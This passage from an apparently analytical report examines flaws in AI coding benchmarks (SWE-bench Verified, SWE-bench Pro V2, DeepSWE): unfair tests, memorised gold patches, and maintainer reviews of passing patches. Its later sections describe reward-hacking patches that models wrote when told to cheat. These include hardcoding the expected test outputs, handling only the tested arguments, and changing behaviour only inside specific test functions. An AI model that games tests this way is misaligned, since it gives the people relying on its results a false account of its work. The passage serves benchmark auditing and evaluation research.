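Their two reasons for confidence also look weaker in hindsight. The first was that project maintainers had vetted every fix before merging it, but they were judging that particular fix, not whether its tests would accept others. The second was the 2024 screening.

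Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", though it still cites the old 5–10% estimate. Epoch also excludes 16 tasks on which correct work can fail because they do not run reliably on its machines, for instance when a test needs network access. Most of the 16 are solvable elsewhere, so the effect on scores is small. Other developers have excluded different tasks. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500, and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489.

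### Checking every task

Choosing tasks that o3 failed inflates the 59.4% figure, but the full set still contains at least 82 flawed tasks. Finding out how many more there are requires examining the tasks that models usually solve. Two later studies covered all 500 tasks.

Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, compared each issue with the pull request that fixed it, reading the discussions around both. They found a mismatch in 68 of the 500 tasks (13.6%). The mismatch rate was 41.2% among the 34 tasks that none of the 131 agents on the public leaderboard had solved and 5.7% among tasks that more than 100 agents had solved, so the rate an audit finds depends heavily on which tasks it samples.

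Wang and colleagues studied the whole set and found 68 flawed tasks, fewer than OpenAI found in about a quarter of it, because they were counting something different. In 30 of the 68, the original fix was incomplete or introduced a new bug, which does not always make the grading unfair. They recorded only one task whose tests require exact wording that the issue does not give. They worked mainly from what people had written about each change, and a maintainer has little reason to complain in a discussion that a test relies on a particular function name.

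Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, came closer to OpenAI's criterion. They gave two models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, each task's description and tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They counted a task's tests as too strict only if both answers were no, which was the case for 117 of the 500 tasks (23%). The rate again depended on difficulty. It was 85% among tasks that none of the top 30 submissions had solved, and 5% among tasks that nearly all of them had solved.

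Two model judges are a fast and fallible check, but Aggarwal and Hu measured their accuracy on tasks whose status was already fairly clear, mostly from human reviews. Together, the judges flagged 89% of the tasks with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. Correcting the 23% figure for these error rates barely changes it, though the correction may not hold for borderline tasks, which the measurements left out.

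If the 117 include nearly all of OpenAI's 82, about 35 of the 362 tasks outside the re-audit would be flawed, or around 10%. This is a rough estimate, since the two groups used different definitions. If it is close, the rate among o3's failures is about six times the rate elsewhere, and those failures contain about 70% of all the flawed tasks. OpenAI's sample would then greatly overstate the overall rate, but checking o3's failures would be a very efficient way to find flawed tasks.

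Another worry about selecting failures is that reviewers who see a capable model repeatedly fail a task may be inclined to blame the task. Aggarwal and Hu's second experiment helps address this because it involved running code. They collected 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests on the flagged tasks, all from the top 30 submissions. A model then loosened test requirements that went beyond the task description. When the researchers re-ran the patches, 61% passed.

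In one task, django-11790, a form field had lost the attribute that limits how many characters a user can type. The original test requires the limit to be stored as the number 255. Many patches stored it as the text "255", which produces the same web page. Once the test checked the page instead, 22 of 23 failed patches passed.

Loosening even a fair test lets more patches through, so Aggarwal and Hu also had the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged. On those tasks, 29% of the patches that had failed now passed. The difference between flagged and unflagged tasks was largest among those that no top submission had solved. On the flagged ones, 545 of the 745 re-run patches passed the loosened tests, compared with none of 30 on the unflagged ones. The unflagged sample is small, but the result suggests that when every top submission fails a flagged task, the tests are often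 the reason.

Some of the rescued patches are probably still wrong. For pylint-4661, which concerns where Pylint should store its data, the loosened test would accept a temporary folder that the issue gives no reason to use. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges, so its judgments were not fully independent. If every rescued patch counted as correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks. Aggarwal and Hu rightly treat this as an upper bound.

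### Passing tasks that should be impossible

Models now score well above 83.6%, the highest score possible if nobody could solve the 82 flawed tasks. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in the model's system card (a document describing a new model's test results). By September, the leaderboard on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) page listed seven models at 95% or higher. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored 97%, which means it failed 15 tasks and must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones.

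OpenAI had seen a smaller version of this with GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company's staff considered almost impossible. One was django-14725, a task from the web framework Django, where the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the description does not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions that `edit_only` may have been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2 and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django did add the parameter in version 4.1, and the model had evidently learned about it in training, probably from the release notes.

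A pass is usually weak evidence that a model remembers the fix, because a good model would often pass anyway, but it is much stronger evidence when the description omits something the tests require. Suppose a model would choose the right parameter name 80% of the time if it remembered the fix and 2% of the time if it didn't. A pass would then multiply the odds that the model remembers the fix by 40. If the 2% were 70%, as it might be on a fair task, a pass would barely change the odds. These numbers are invented, and the chance of choosing the right name without remembering the fix will vary a lot between tasks. `get_annotation` is a fairly natural name for a function that gets annotations, and OpenAI acknowledges that some models might guess it.

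The 31 passes accounted for 6.2 points of GPT-5.2's score, slightly more than the best published score had improved over the previous six months.

According to Glaese, this discovery led OpenAI to look more widely for memorised tasks. It had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for 15 turns on each task. GPT-5 could see the gold patch, so in the worst cases another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. OpenAI found that all three models had memorised some of the tasks. Given little more than a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers. Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code that one fix had changed.

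A model that knows a task may still pass it for other reasons. The `edit_only` reasoning is better evidence than any of these quotations that models passed because of what they knew. Models can also pass flawed tasks honestly, by picking up a project's naming habits from the surrounding code. Some of the 82 may also be less flawed than the engineers thought.

Anthropic tried to measure how much memorisation affected its own scores. A model compared every submitted patch with the gold patch and estimated the probability that it was memorised, looking for signs such as identical code where other approaches would have worked. In one task, Mythos Preview worked out and tested its own solution, then reproduced the exact helper functions of the gold patch. When Anthropic removed all the suspicious tasks, which made up 8% to 15% of each benchmark at its usual threshold, Mythos Preview's lead over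 Claude Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concluded that memorisation does not explain the improvement.

That is reasonable evidence about the lead, but weaker evidence about the 82 flawed tasks. A screen for copied code could easily miss a model that remembers one parameter name and writes everything else itself, and that name may be all the model needs to remember to pass a narrow test.

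OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. A few months later, it estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

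## Three audits of the same 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks

Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, built SWE-bench Pro as a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. The public part has 731 tasks from 11 actively maintained projects, written in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, and the gold patches often change several files. To address vague issues, Scale gave each task a human-written instruction with a problem statement, a list of requirements and a description of any new functions the solution must provide. In principle, this should prevent cases like pylint-4551, where the tests relied on a function name that wasn't in the issue.

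Hidden tests still determine the score on these tasks. Three audits of the tasks came out between July and November 2026, and each later audit found kinds of problems that the previous one had mostly missed.

### OpenAI's audit

By the time OpenAI re-audited the public tasks, the best models' score on them had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly "broken", OpenAI's word for seriously flawed. Two reviews of the flagged tasks then ran in parallel.

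In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times inside its own environment. They read the surrounding code to see whether a competent programmer could infer a missing detail from the project's conventions. A researcher then read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other review, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's headline estimate of about 30% lies between the two.

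Both percentages use all 731 tasks as the denominator, although neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. The percentages are therefore lower bounds if the reviewers judged correctly, like the ImageNet error rate based on flagged images. The engineers confirmed 87% of the filter's flags, so few were false alarms, but this doesn't measure how many broken tasks the filter missed.

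OpenAI sorted the flaws into four types. Overly strict tests, instructions that omit something the tests require, and misleading instructions all cause false fails. Low-coverage tests cause false passes. The engineers' labels overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases. They disagreed most about low coverage, which the agents identified as the problem in 4.1% of all tasks (about 30) and the engineers in 9.4% (about 69).

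Even the engineers' figure is probably too low, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and when a test accepts bad work, there is no failure to investigate.

Models also scored well despite the flaws. If all 249 broken tasks were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be 65.9%. Low-coverage tests make a task easier, so excluding the 69 tasks with that main complaint from the 249 gives a fairer ceiling of 75.4%. A score of 80.3% is 36 tasks above that. Some of these passes could be lucky guesses about an unstated detail. Others could be copies of the original fix. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) documents that agents often found this fix in the project's history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis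 had already dropped the benchmark for this reason.

OpenAI has an interest in the result, since its models are scored on SWE-bench Pro and tests that reject correct work make them look worse. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that the audit appeared in the same week as OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the flaws also affect competitors' models, and the finding was awkward for OpenAI, which had recommended the benchmark in February and had to withdraw the recommendation. OpenAI called for experienced developers to write new benchmarks from scratch, and did not publish a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro.

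### Scale AI's repair

In October, Scale AI and the AI lab Reflection AI released a repaired version of the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes three rounds of work on the 731 tasks.

The first round repaired only 40 container images, the packaged software environments in which the tasks run. Some had gold patches that included test files, and others had instructions in a nonstandard format.

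In the second round, an automated audit checked whether each task was suitably difficult, whether its instruction matched its tests, and whether its grading could be gamed. It flagged 387 tasks (53%). Engineers revised these and repeated the audit until about 700 of the 731 tasks passed. The team also removed the projects' later history from the images and cut off network access, so agents could no longer look up the fix.

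Engineers who keep revising a task until an automated audit approves it will remove the flaws that audit can detect. The third round used two different audits, which flagged 200 tasks (27%), although nearly all of the tasks had just passed the previous round. OpenAI's agents also called 200 tasks broken, but that was a different set, and the equal numbers are a coincidence.

In one of the two audits, an AI agent read each task's instruction and compared it with the tests and gold patch, without running anything, and a person reviewed its flags. This audit flagged 161 tasks. In the other, two strong models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, each attempted every task in two set-ups, and a model judge decided whether the model or the task caused each failure. This audit flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the reading audit had missed.

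So the two audits had only 15 flagged tasks in common. If they had picked tasks independently, about 12 would have overlapped. The two methods evidently find quite different problems, so a team that used only one would miss most of what the other finds.

A task from Vuls, a security scanner, shows what the failure audit can add. The model has to make Vuls list the applications installed on a Mac. The instruction is to use the name of an application's folder when the application's own name is unreadable. Two of the four set-ups did this and reported `Sample.app`, but the hidden test requires `Sample`, because the gold patch removes the ending. Someone reading the files could easily overlook this mismatch until two capable agents had followed the instruction and failed. After the engineers added the missing detail to the instruction, all five systems that Dan and colleagues compared solved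 the task, which none of the earlier set-ups had solved.

### What the engineers decided

Twenty-three contracted engineers, each working in a programming language they use professionally, judged all 200 flagged tasks. They spent 404 hours, about two hours per task. They had to cite the file and line that supported each decision. The most serious flags also got a second independent review and a third check by the project team.

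The engineers' single criterion was that an instruction must state any behaviour that the gold patch adds and a hidden test checks, but must not explain how the gold patch implements it. This rule distinguishes two opposite complaints, that too little detail makes the tests unfair and that too much gives away the solution. For example, one instruction for the email program Tutanota specified which block of code to change. The engineers replaced this with a description of the error the program should report when decryption fails.

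The engineers removed a task if its tests or environment were at fault. They did not change tests to fit an instruction, or instructions to fit a wrong test. They removed 73 tasks for such faults and edited the instructions of 69 others, 16 of which were left out of the release.

The engineers also rejected the flags on 45 tasks (22.5% of those flagged) and left those tasks unchanged. Of these, 26 had been flagged for instructions that supposedly gave away the solution, more than the 22 tasks that Dan and colleagues finally listed as having this problem. The automated flags were therefore unreliable for detecting it. Without the engineers' review, the benchmark could have lost or altered dozens of sound tasks.

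To check a repair, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch wrote a solution from the edited instruction alone. The edit was acceptable only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is better evidence than rereading the instruction, because a reader who knows the expected answer may not notice that the instruction omits it.

One successful solution doesn't prove that every correct solution would pass. If a test requires an arbitrary choice that half of all engineers would happen to make, a single attempt would miss the problem half the time. The check also doesn't reveal low-coverage tests, because the engineer is trying to write a correct solution.

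### Why 66% and 30% do not conflict

After a final review of the whole set, Dan and colleagues had repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, a total of 480, or 66% of the original benchmark. They counted each task once, under the problem that its main edit addressed:

| Problem | Repaired | Discarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction gives away the solution or test details | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | 15 |
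| Tests require something the instruction omits | 119 | 22 | 141 |
| Tests check too little, or check incidental details | 1 | 33 | 34 |
| Grading set-up or environment is faulty | 228 | 19 | 247 |
| Miscellaneous | 15 | 6 | 21 |
| Total | 391 | 89 | 480 |

The 66% is more than double OpenAI's estimate, mainly because it includes 228 repairs to the grading set-up or environment. In 223 of those tasks, the team changed only grading files, such as the script that runs the tests or the program that reads their output. In the other five, it added a fact about the environment to the instruction, such as the lack of network access. Without these 228 tasks, the count falls to 252, or 34.5% of the benchmark, close to the 34.1% that OpenAI's engineers found.

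OpenAI's four types of flaw all concern the instruction and what the tests check, so a faulty test script would not clearly fit any of them. Such a script can still fail correct work. Many of the Go tasks ran the whole project's tests when only one part mattered, and some runs failed because they ran out of memory or time. Many of the 228 would probably count as flawed under the definition used here, but a script that occasionally crashes affects scores much less than a test that rejects every reasonable solution. The 66% is best read as the share of tasks that somebody changed or removed, since it is a poor measure of how often the old grades were wrong.

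The close match between 34.5% and 34.1% is partly luck. The 252 tasks include 21 miscellaneous ones, most of which had no confirmed flaw. Dan and colleagues also used a stricter standard for instructions. OpenAI counted a missing requirement only if a solver could not reasonably infer it, but V2's engineers required the instruction to state every tested behaviour. Of the 119 repairs for missing requirements, 94 came from the final review rather than from a flag the engineers had confirmed, so many of those gaps may have been minor. Even identical totals would not show that the two audits picked the same tasks.

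The number of repairs also depends on where the repairers start. Dan and colleagues mention another group that revised only 102 tasks to make SWE-Bench Pro Verified. That group started from public complaints and outside audits, including OpenAI's, and did not examine every task from scratch.

The 480 do not include faults in the grading code that all tasks share. One task in Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, asks for a change to the configuration format. Every correct patch also updates an example configuration file, but the hidden tests come with their own changes to the same file. The old grading code could not combine the two sets of changes, so it failed the patch without testing it properly. Conflicts like this caused 44 runs in total to fail for Opus 5 and another model, GLM-5.3. A different bug, which affected 47 tasks, made the grading code drop some test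 failures, so a failing patch could pass.

### Scores after the repair

V2 has 642 tasks. The gold patch passes all of them, and submitting no change fails all of them. Opus 5 solved all but four (99.4%), and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solved 87.2%. Each task was solved by at least one of the strongest models.

These results are good evidence that the repair removed most of the causes of false fails. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks with repaired instructions. None of the set-ups they tried had solved the old versions of 18 of these tasks, and all the strongest systems now solve 15 of those 18.

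The team also picked a "Hard" set of 51 tasks that at least two of five model families had failed. Reviewers later edited the instructions of 39 of the 51 (76%). The final review changed the instructions of roughly one in five tasks across the whole benchmark. Here again, the tasks that models fail are most likely to be flawed, although reviewers may simply have read the hard tasks more closely.

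But the 99.4% score depends on the quality of the tests. If a test accepts incomplete work, the task still looks solvable, the gold patch still passes and an empty patch still fails. None of these checks uses a plausible but wrong patch.

Dan and colleagues had an interest in presenting V2 as sound. Scale AI made the original benchmark, and Jeff Da, one of the V2 paper's two lead authors, also co-wrote the first paper. Their admission that two-thirds of the tasks needed work reflects badly on the old version but strengthens the case for the new one. Their claim that V2 is harder to game therefore needed an outside test more than their list of old defects did.

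### Attacks on the repaired tasks

A month later, Rajan (2026) ran that test in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, having Claude Sonnet 5.5 try to pass V2 tasks with wrong patches. Rajan sampled 100 of the 642 tasks, spread across the projects. The model made two attempts at each task, one with only the information an ordinary agent gets and one with the hidden tests as well.

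Rajan counted a patch as a successful attack only if it passed the tests but failed an additional test that the gold patch passed, with both patches run in the task's own environment. The additional test was needed because a model whose patch passed the original tests might have fixed the problem properly.

At least one attack succeeded on 23 of the 100 tasks. The 95% Wilson confidence interval is about 16% to 32%, or roughly 100 to 210 of the 642 tasks. This interval accounts only for sampling error. The model had only one attempt in each setting, so a more persistent attacker would probably succeed on more tasks.

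On another 35 of the 100 tasks, the model submitted a patch that passed, but Rajan's checks did not settle whether it was correct. If all of those patches were wrong, the rate would be 58%.

Some of the successful patches were crude. One task was to write a program that rewrites database queries, but the model submitted a table of the 16 queries in the tests with their expected results. Another was to add a security option that rejects untrusted arguments, but the model's version rejected only the two arguments used in the tests. Both patches special-case the tests, as in the February example.

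V2's engineers classed only 34 of the original 731 tasks (4.7%) as insufficiently tested, and they discarded 33 of these before Rajan took the sample. If 23% of the remaining 642 tasks (about 148) are hackable, the engineers removed fewer than one in five of the hackable tasks. This comparison is rough because "hackable" is a broader category than what the engineers meant by "insufficiently tested".

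The difference in definitions probably explains much of the gap. The reading audit looked for changed behaviour that no test exercises. In one Flipt task that the engineers discarded, the tests covered only the error cases of a new cache, a store that keeps recent results for reuse. A cache that never stored anything would have passed. But the tests do exercise the security option, with two examples. An engineer checking whether each requirement has a test could reasonably approve the task, while a model trying to cheat needs to handle only those two arguments.

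V2's engineers also focused mostly on whether the tests accepted correct solutions. They wrote such solutions to check, but no step in their judging of flags required them to write wrong ones. When they recognised a weak test, they did not write a better one, so they discarded 33 of the 34 tasks. Rajan supplied a new test for each of the 23 hackable tasks that rejects the wrong patch and accepts the gold patch.

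The main weakness of the 23% figure is that models judged every case, with no human labels. The additional test can show that a patch behaves differently from the gold patch, but someone still has to decide whether the task required the behaviour being tested. Rajan's own experiments with model judges are a reason to be cautious about leaving that decision to models. In the two examples above, though, it is hard to see how a person could disagree with them.

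Rajan, the paper's sole author, offers a scanner that looks for this kind of flaw, and so benefits if such flaws seem common. But not all of Rajan's revisions raised the numbers. The first version of the paper reported that 28.6% of a sample from SWE-bench Verified was hackable, and a later version lowered this to 22.4% after closer checks.

### How much the attacker matters

The SWE-bench Verified sample consisted of 49 tasks from two projects, Astropy and Django. The attacking model received the issue, its fail-to-pass tests, and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, with instructions not to reproduce that fix. It could propose up to three patches. Rajan discarded any that matched the gold patch line for line. For the rest, another model wrote a script that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and compared the results with those of the gold patch. A task counted as hackable if a passing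 patch gave a different result on any input.

With the older Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%) were hackable. With Sonnet 5.5, an average of 57.8% were hackable over three runs, and 35 tasks were hackable in at least one run. The tests were the same, so the rate depends on the attacker as much as on the benchmark, and will probably rise as models improve.

The simplest exploit involves Django's handling of memory views, which let Python programs refer to binary data without copying it. Django was supposed to return whatever data the memory view contained. The test used the data `b'memoryview'`, and the attacking model wrote code that returned those bytes for every memory view. Another patch checked whether particular test functions were running and changed its behavior only inside them.

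Most of the differences were less blatant, and some may be harmless. Two correct patches can behave differently on an unusual input that the issue never mentions. Rajan therefore also reports how often the difference appeared on an input that the issue itself describes:

| Attacker | Lines of the gold patch shown | Different on any input | Different on an input from the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | Yes | 22.4% | 8.2% |
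| Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | No | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last row is closest to an ordinary agent's situation because the attacker did not see the gold patch, though it could still read the fail-to-pass tests. Without a gold patch to avoid, the model often solved the task by accident. Of the 91 patches that passed, 28 were the same as the gold patch. For a small bug, the shortest way to pass the tests is often to fix the bug, so an audit that counted every pass as an exploit would exaggerate the problem.

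The table also shows that the figures for V2 (23%) and SWE-bench Verified (57.8%) were measured differently, so they don't establish that V2 is better tested. On V2, Rajan required a patch that models judged to be wrong, while on SWE-bench Verified any difference from the gold patch was enough. The attacker on V2 also did not see part of the gold patch. The comparable figure for SWE-bench Verified is probably between 10% and 32%, a range that includes V2's 23%. The 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks were also the first in the dataset (minus one that would not run properly), not a random sample of all 500.

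### Hackable tasks and hacked tasks

Rajan's attackers were instructed to cheat, so their success rate does not measure how often ordinary agents do. To see whether weak tests inflate ordinary scores, Rajan examined 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. They passed the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of that gap arises because the comparison group includes tasks with tests so strict that hardly anything passes them. In that run, the attacker could produce a passing patch, right or wrong, for 32 tasks, which included all 28 hackable ones. When Rajan compared hackable tasks only with others that the attacker could pass, a single run no longer showed a clear difference. Combining three runs did show one, but Rajan calls the effect modest.

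Yao and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol twice on every task in SWE-bench Verified and the original SWE-bench Pro, without instructing it to cheat. They then used an automated audit to check the passing patches for violated requirements. On SWE-bench Verified, 61 of 805 passing runs (7.6%) failed the audit, compared with 219 of 751 (29.2%) on SWE-bench Pro.

Models also made these judgments, each backed by a test run, and the SWE-bench Pro figure predates the V2 repair. Even so, the results differ greatly from those of the attacks. Models that tried to get bad patches past SWE-bench Verified's tests could do so easily, but few of the passing patches that Yao and colleagues examined were bad. SWE-bench Pro's tasks are longer and have more requirements, so an agent honestly trying to solve one has more chances to leave something out.

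## Patches that passed their tests, reviewed again

In a real project, a maintainer reviews each patch before merging it. SWE-bench has no such step, so one way to re-audit its passing patches is to have maintainers review them. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of this kind.

### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed patches from existing runs of GPT-5 and four Claude models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest from late 2025.

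The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches and 47 gold patches on GitHub, in private copies of their projects as they stood at the time of each issue. METR's per-model counts add up to 265 patches that had passed the tests, so the 296 probably include 31 failed ones from a side check. METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a test-based grader but not who had written each one, though a maintainer might recognise a fix that the project had already merged. They accepted each patch or requested changes, as they normally would, but they could not run the project's automatic checks and did not require patches to include tests.

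The maintainers accepted only 68% of the gold patches, although their own projects had merged all of them. They rated the average gold patch as about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over small matters on which maintainers differ. Because a rejection alone doesn't prove that a patch is bad, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted therefore scores 50%.

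METR's counts imply that the models passed the tests on roughly 56% of tasks. If every patch that failed the tests counts as rejected, maintainers accepted about 21%, and the average gap between the two rates is 34.9 percentage points. Normalising the acceptance rate by dividing it by 0.68 raises it to about 31%, and METR puts the normalised gap at 24.2 points. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would reject nearly half of the passing patches.

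The gap is real, but its size is not known to a tenth of a point. With only 47 gold patches, the 95% confidence interval for the 68% figure runs from about 54% to 80%, which would give normalised gaps of roughly 17 and 30 points respectively. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The gap also varied by project, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest, where one person made all the decisions.

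### Wrong patches and unwelcome ones

The maintainers also gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not fix the issue or had bugs, some broke other code, and some had poor code quality, such as verbosity or ignoring the project's conventions. The first two kinds are false passes, since the tests are meant to catch both, but a clumsy patch that fixes the issue is not, because the benchmark only requires a fix. The 24.2 points therefore overstate how often the tests gave the wrong grade.

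The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not fix the issue. The main change with Claude Opus 4 was an increase in patches that passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

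METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as acceptable if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The gap before normalising fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points, so about a third of it came from patches that maintainers considered nearly ready. The other rejected patches needed more work, but a low rating can reflect bad code as well as a failure to fix the problem.

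The choice of grader matters a lot for forecasts. METR often describes a model by its time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate is about 50 minutes based on test results and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' reviews. SWE-bench tasks vary too little in length for either number to be precise.

To check for false fails, METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. The maintainers found a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%). Most of OpenAI's 82 flawed tasks reject correct work, and the gap between the two results has several possible explanations. METR's sample of 27 issues was small and not chosen at random, and even a random sample with this result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%. The maintainers also reject a third of gold patches,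 so they will reject some correct patches that the tests wrongly failed. OpenAI looked only at tasks that o3 had trouble solving, where flaws are concentrated.

METR does not claim that the models are incapable of writing mergeable code, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The study also isn't a fair comparison with human developers, because they usually revise a patch after feedback and the models had a single attempt. METR thinks benchmarks still have some use, but that a score of 60% doesn't mean a model can resolve 60% of real issues. There is some evidence that maintainers' acceptance rates rise more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the analysis includes only models that led the field at release. Much stronger models have come out since, and their passing patches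 may fare better.

METR had made a smaller comparison in 2025, with 18 tasks and one model. Its own staff reviewed the patches and knew that a model had written them. They were not given gold patches to review, so the study could not measure how often they would reject good work. The tasks were also much harder. Their gold patches changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study, so the results are not directly comparable. The 2026 study is better evidence about SWE-bench scores, but it provides little evidence about large changes.

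### Finding inputs that break a passing patch

A failing test distinguishes wrong patches from unwelcome ones more clearly than a maintainer's decision does. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) looked for tests that would expose errors in the 877 patches with which three coding agents had passed SWE-bench Verified tasks.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so Wang and colleagues first ran each project's other existing test files too, ignoring unreliable tests and checks on code formatting. This caught 68 patches (7.8%) that failed a test the gold patch passes. One patch for Django changed how the framework encodes session data, apparently so that the existing decoding function could not read it. Django's developers had a test for that function, but it was in a file that the benchmark did not run.

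Next, they had a model write new tests that pass on the gold patch and fail on the submitted one, or the reverse. It succeeded for 260 patches (29.6%). Since two correct patches can behave differently, one researcher examined 77 of the 260 by hand, discussing unclear cases with a colleague. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51.

One of the wrong patches concerns points in SymPy. The library rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but when automatic evaluation was switched off, it rejected ordinary points as well. The patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. Ordinary points worked again and the tests passed, but SymPy now accepted imaginary points in that mode too.

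In one undecided case, a user of the plotting library Matplotlib could not save a figure to a file because its canvas could not be saved. The submitted patch leaves the canvas out, so a reloaded figure has none, whereas the gold patch keeps the canvas available after reloading. The issue does not specify which behavior is right, and dropping the unsavable part is common practice.

Scaling up the 22 wrong patches in the sample gives about 74 among the 260. Another 23 had failed the existing tests without showing up in the new ones, which brings the total to about 97, or 11% of all passing patches. This estimate treats every undecided patch as correct. If they were all wrong, the share would be about 31%.

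*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also used a model to write extra tests, and two of its authors reviewed every case in which a patch and the gold patch gave different results. In one task, a function that fits curves to data must handle missing values. The original test has values missing from both coordinates. A patch from IBM's agent dropped the missing values from each coordinate separately and then raised an error if the two lists had different lengths, so it failed when only one coordinate had missing values.

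The new tests revealed weak testing in 26 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and rejected 92 of the 584 passing patches on those tasks (15.7%). That rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because it covers only tasks known to have weak tests. Yu and colleagues also found a fault in the program that reads the test results. When a result ran over two lines, the program could read a comment as the test's name and fail to record whether the test had passed. Fixing this exposed 79 wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified. With both corrections, they found 169 wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified and another 176 in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset. The leading agent's score on SWE-bench Verified fell only from 55.0% to 53.6%, but this tied it with the runner-up.

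A follow-up, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), used a model to invent plausible wrong patches and then write tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the passing patches from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. According to slides for *SWE-ABS* (2026), the top five agents lost 14.56 points on average, compared with 0.70 under UTBoost's tests. Both used the same benchmark, so most of the difference must come from the added tests.

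Some of these rejections are probably unfair. When Yao and colleagues applied the SWE-ABS method to three newer benchmarks, they audited its rejections and agreed with only about half. They note that the method derives expected behavior from the gold patch, so a test may require details that the task leaves open, such as the wording of an error message. Their own rate for SWE-bench Verified was 7.6%. Including the 11% from Wang and colleagues, the three estimates for this benchmark range from about 8% to 20%, though they come from different agents.

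### How TestJack refutes a passing run

Yao and colleagues tried to avoid penalising harmless differences from the gold patch. In their tool, TestJack, a model splits the task description into requirements, looks for any that the submission may violate, and writes a test for each suspected violation. A test counts only if the gold patch passes it and the submission fails it. A second model agent then compares the test with the description and discards it if it checks for something the task does not require. TestJack treats the run as refuted if at least one test survives.

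One of the clearest refutations involves a SWE-bench Pro task to make the music server Navidrome record the image files that belong to each album. The task description says that the database must get a new column for them. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that uses the column but never created it, so the server could not store the images. The patch still passed because the benchmark's only test for this task checks that the server detects an image file in a folder.

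The overall refutation rate, 34.4% of 4,487 passing runs, depends heavily on one of the five benchmarks. DeepSWE supplied 2,848 of the passing runs and 1,240 of the 1,545 refuted ones. Without DeepSWE, the rate is 18.6%.

### 43.5% or 0.9% on DeepSWE

DeepSWE comes from the company Datacurve. Epoch AI describes it as 113 tasks written from scratch for 91 open-source projects in five languages, each with a hand-written grader that checks behaviour without requiring a particular implementation. TestJack refuted 43.5% of the passing runs, although such graders ought to produce fewer false passes than tests taken from old pull requests. A month later, Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches from the DeepSWE leaderboard and confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong.

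| | TestJack audit | Leaderboard check |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | All 113, version 1.0 | 103, version 1.1 |
| Passing work | 2,848 runs released with the benchmark | 1,344 patches from five top models |
| Needed to call work wrong | One failed test that a second model agent approves | A difference shown by running code, then three model verdicts |
| Requirements the task only implies | Count if at least half of the models meet them | Do not count |
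| Wrong | 1,240 (43.5%) | 12 (0.9%) |

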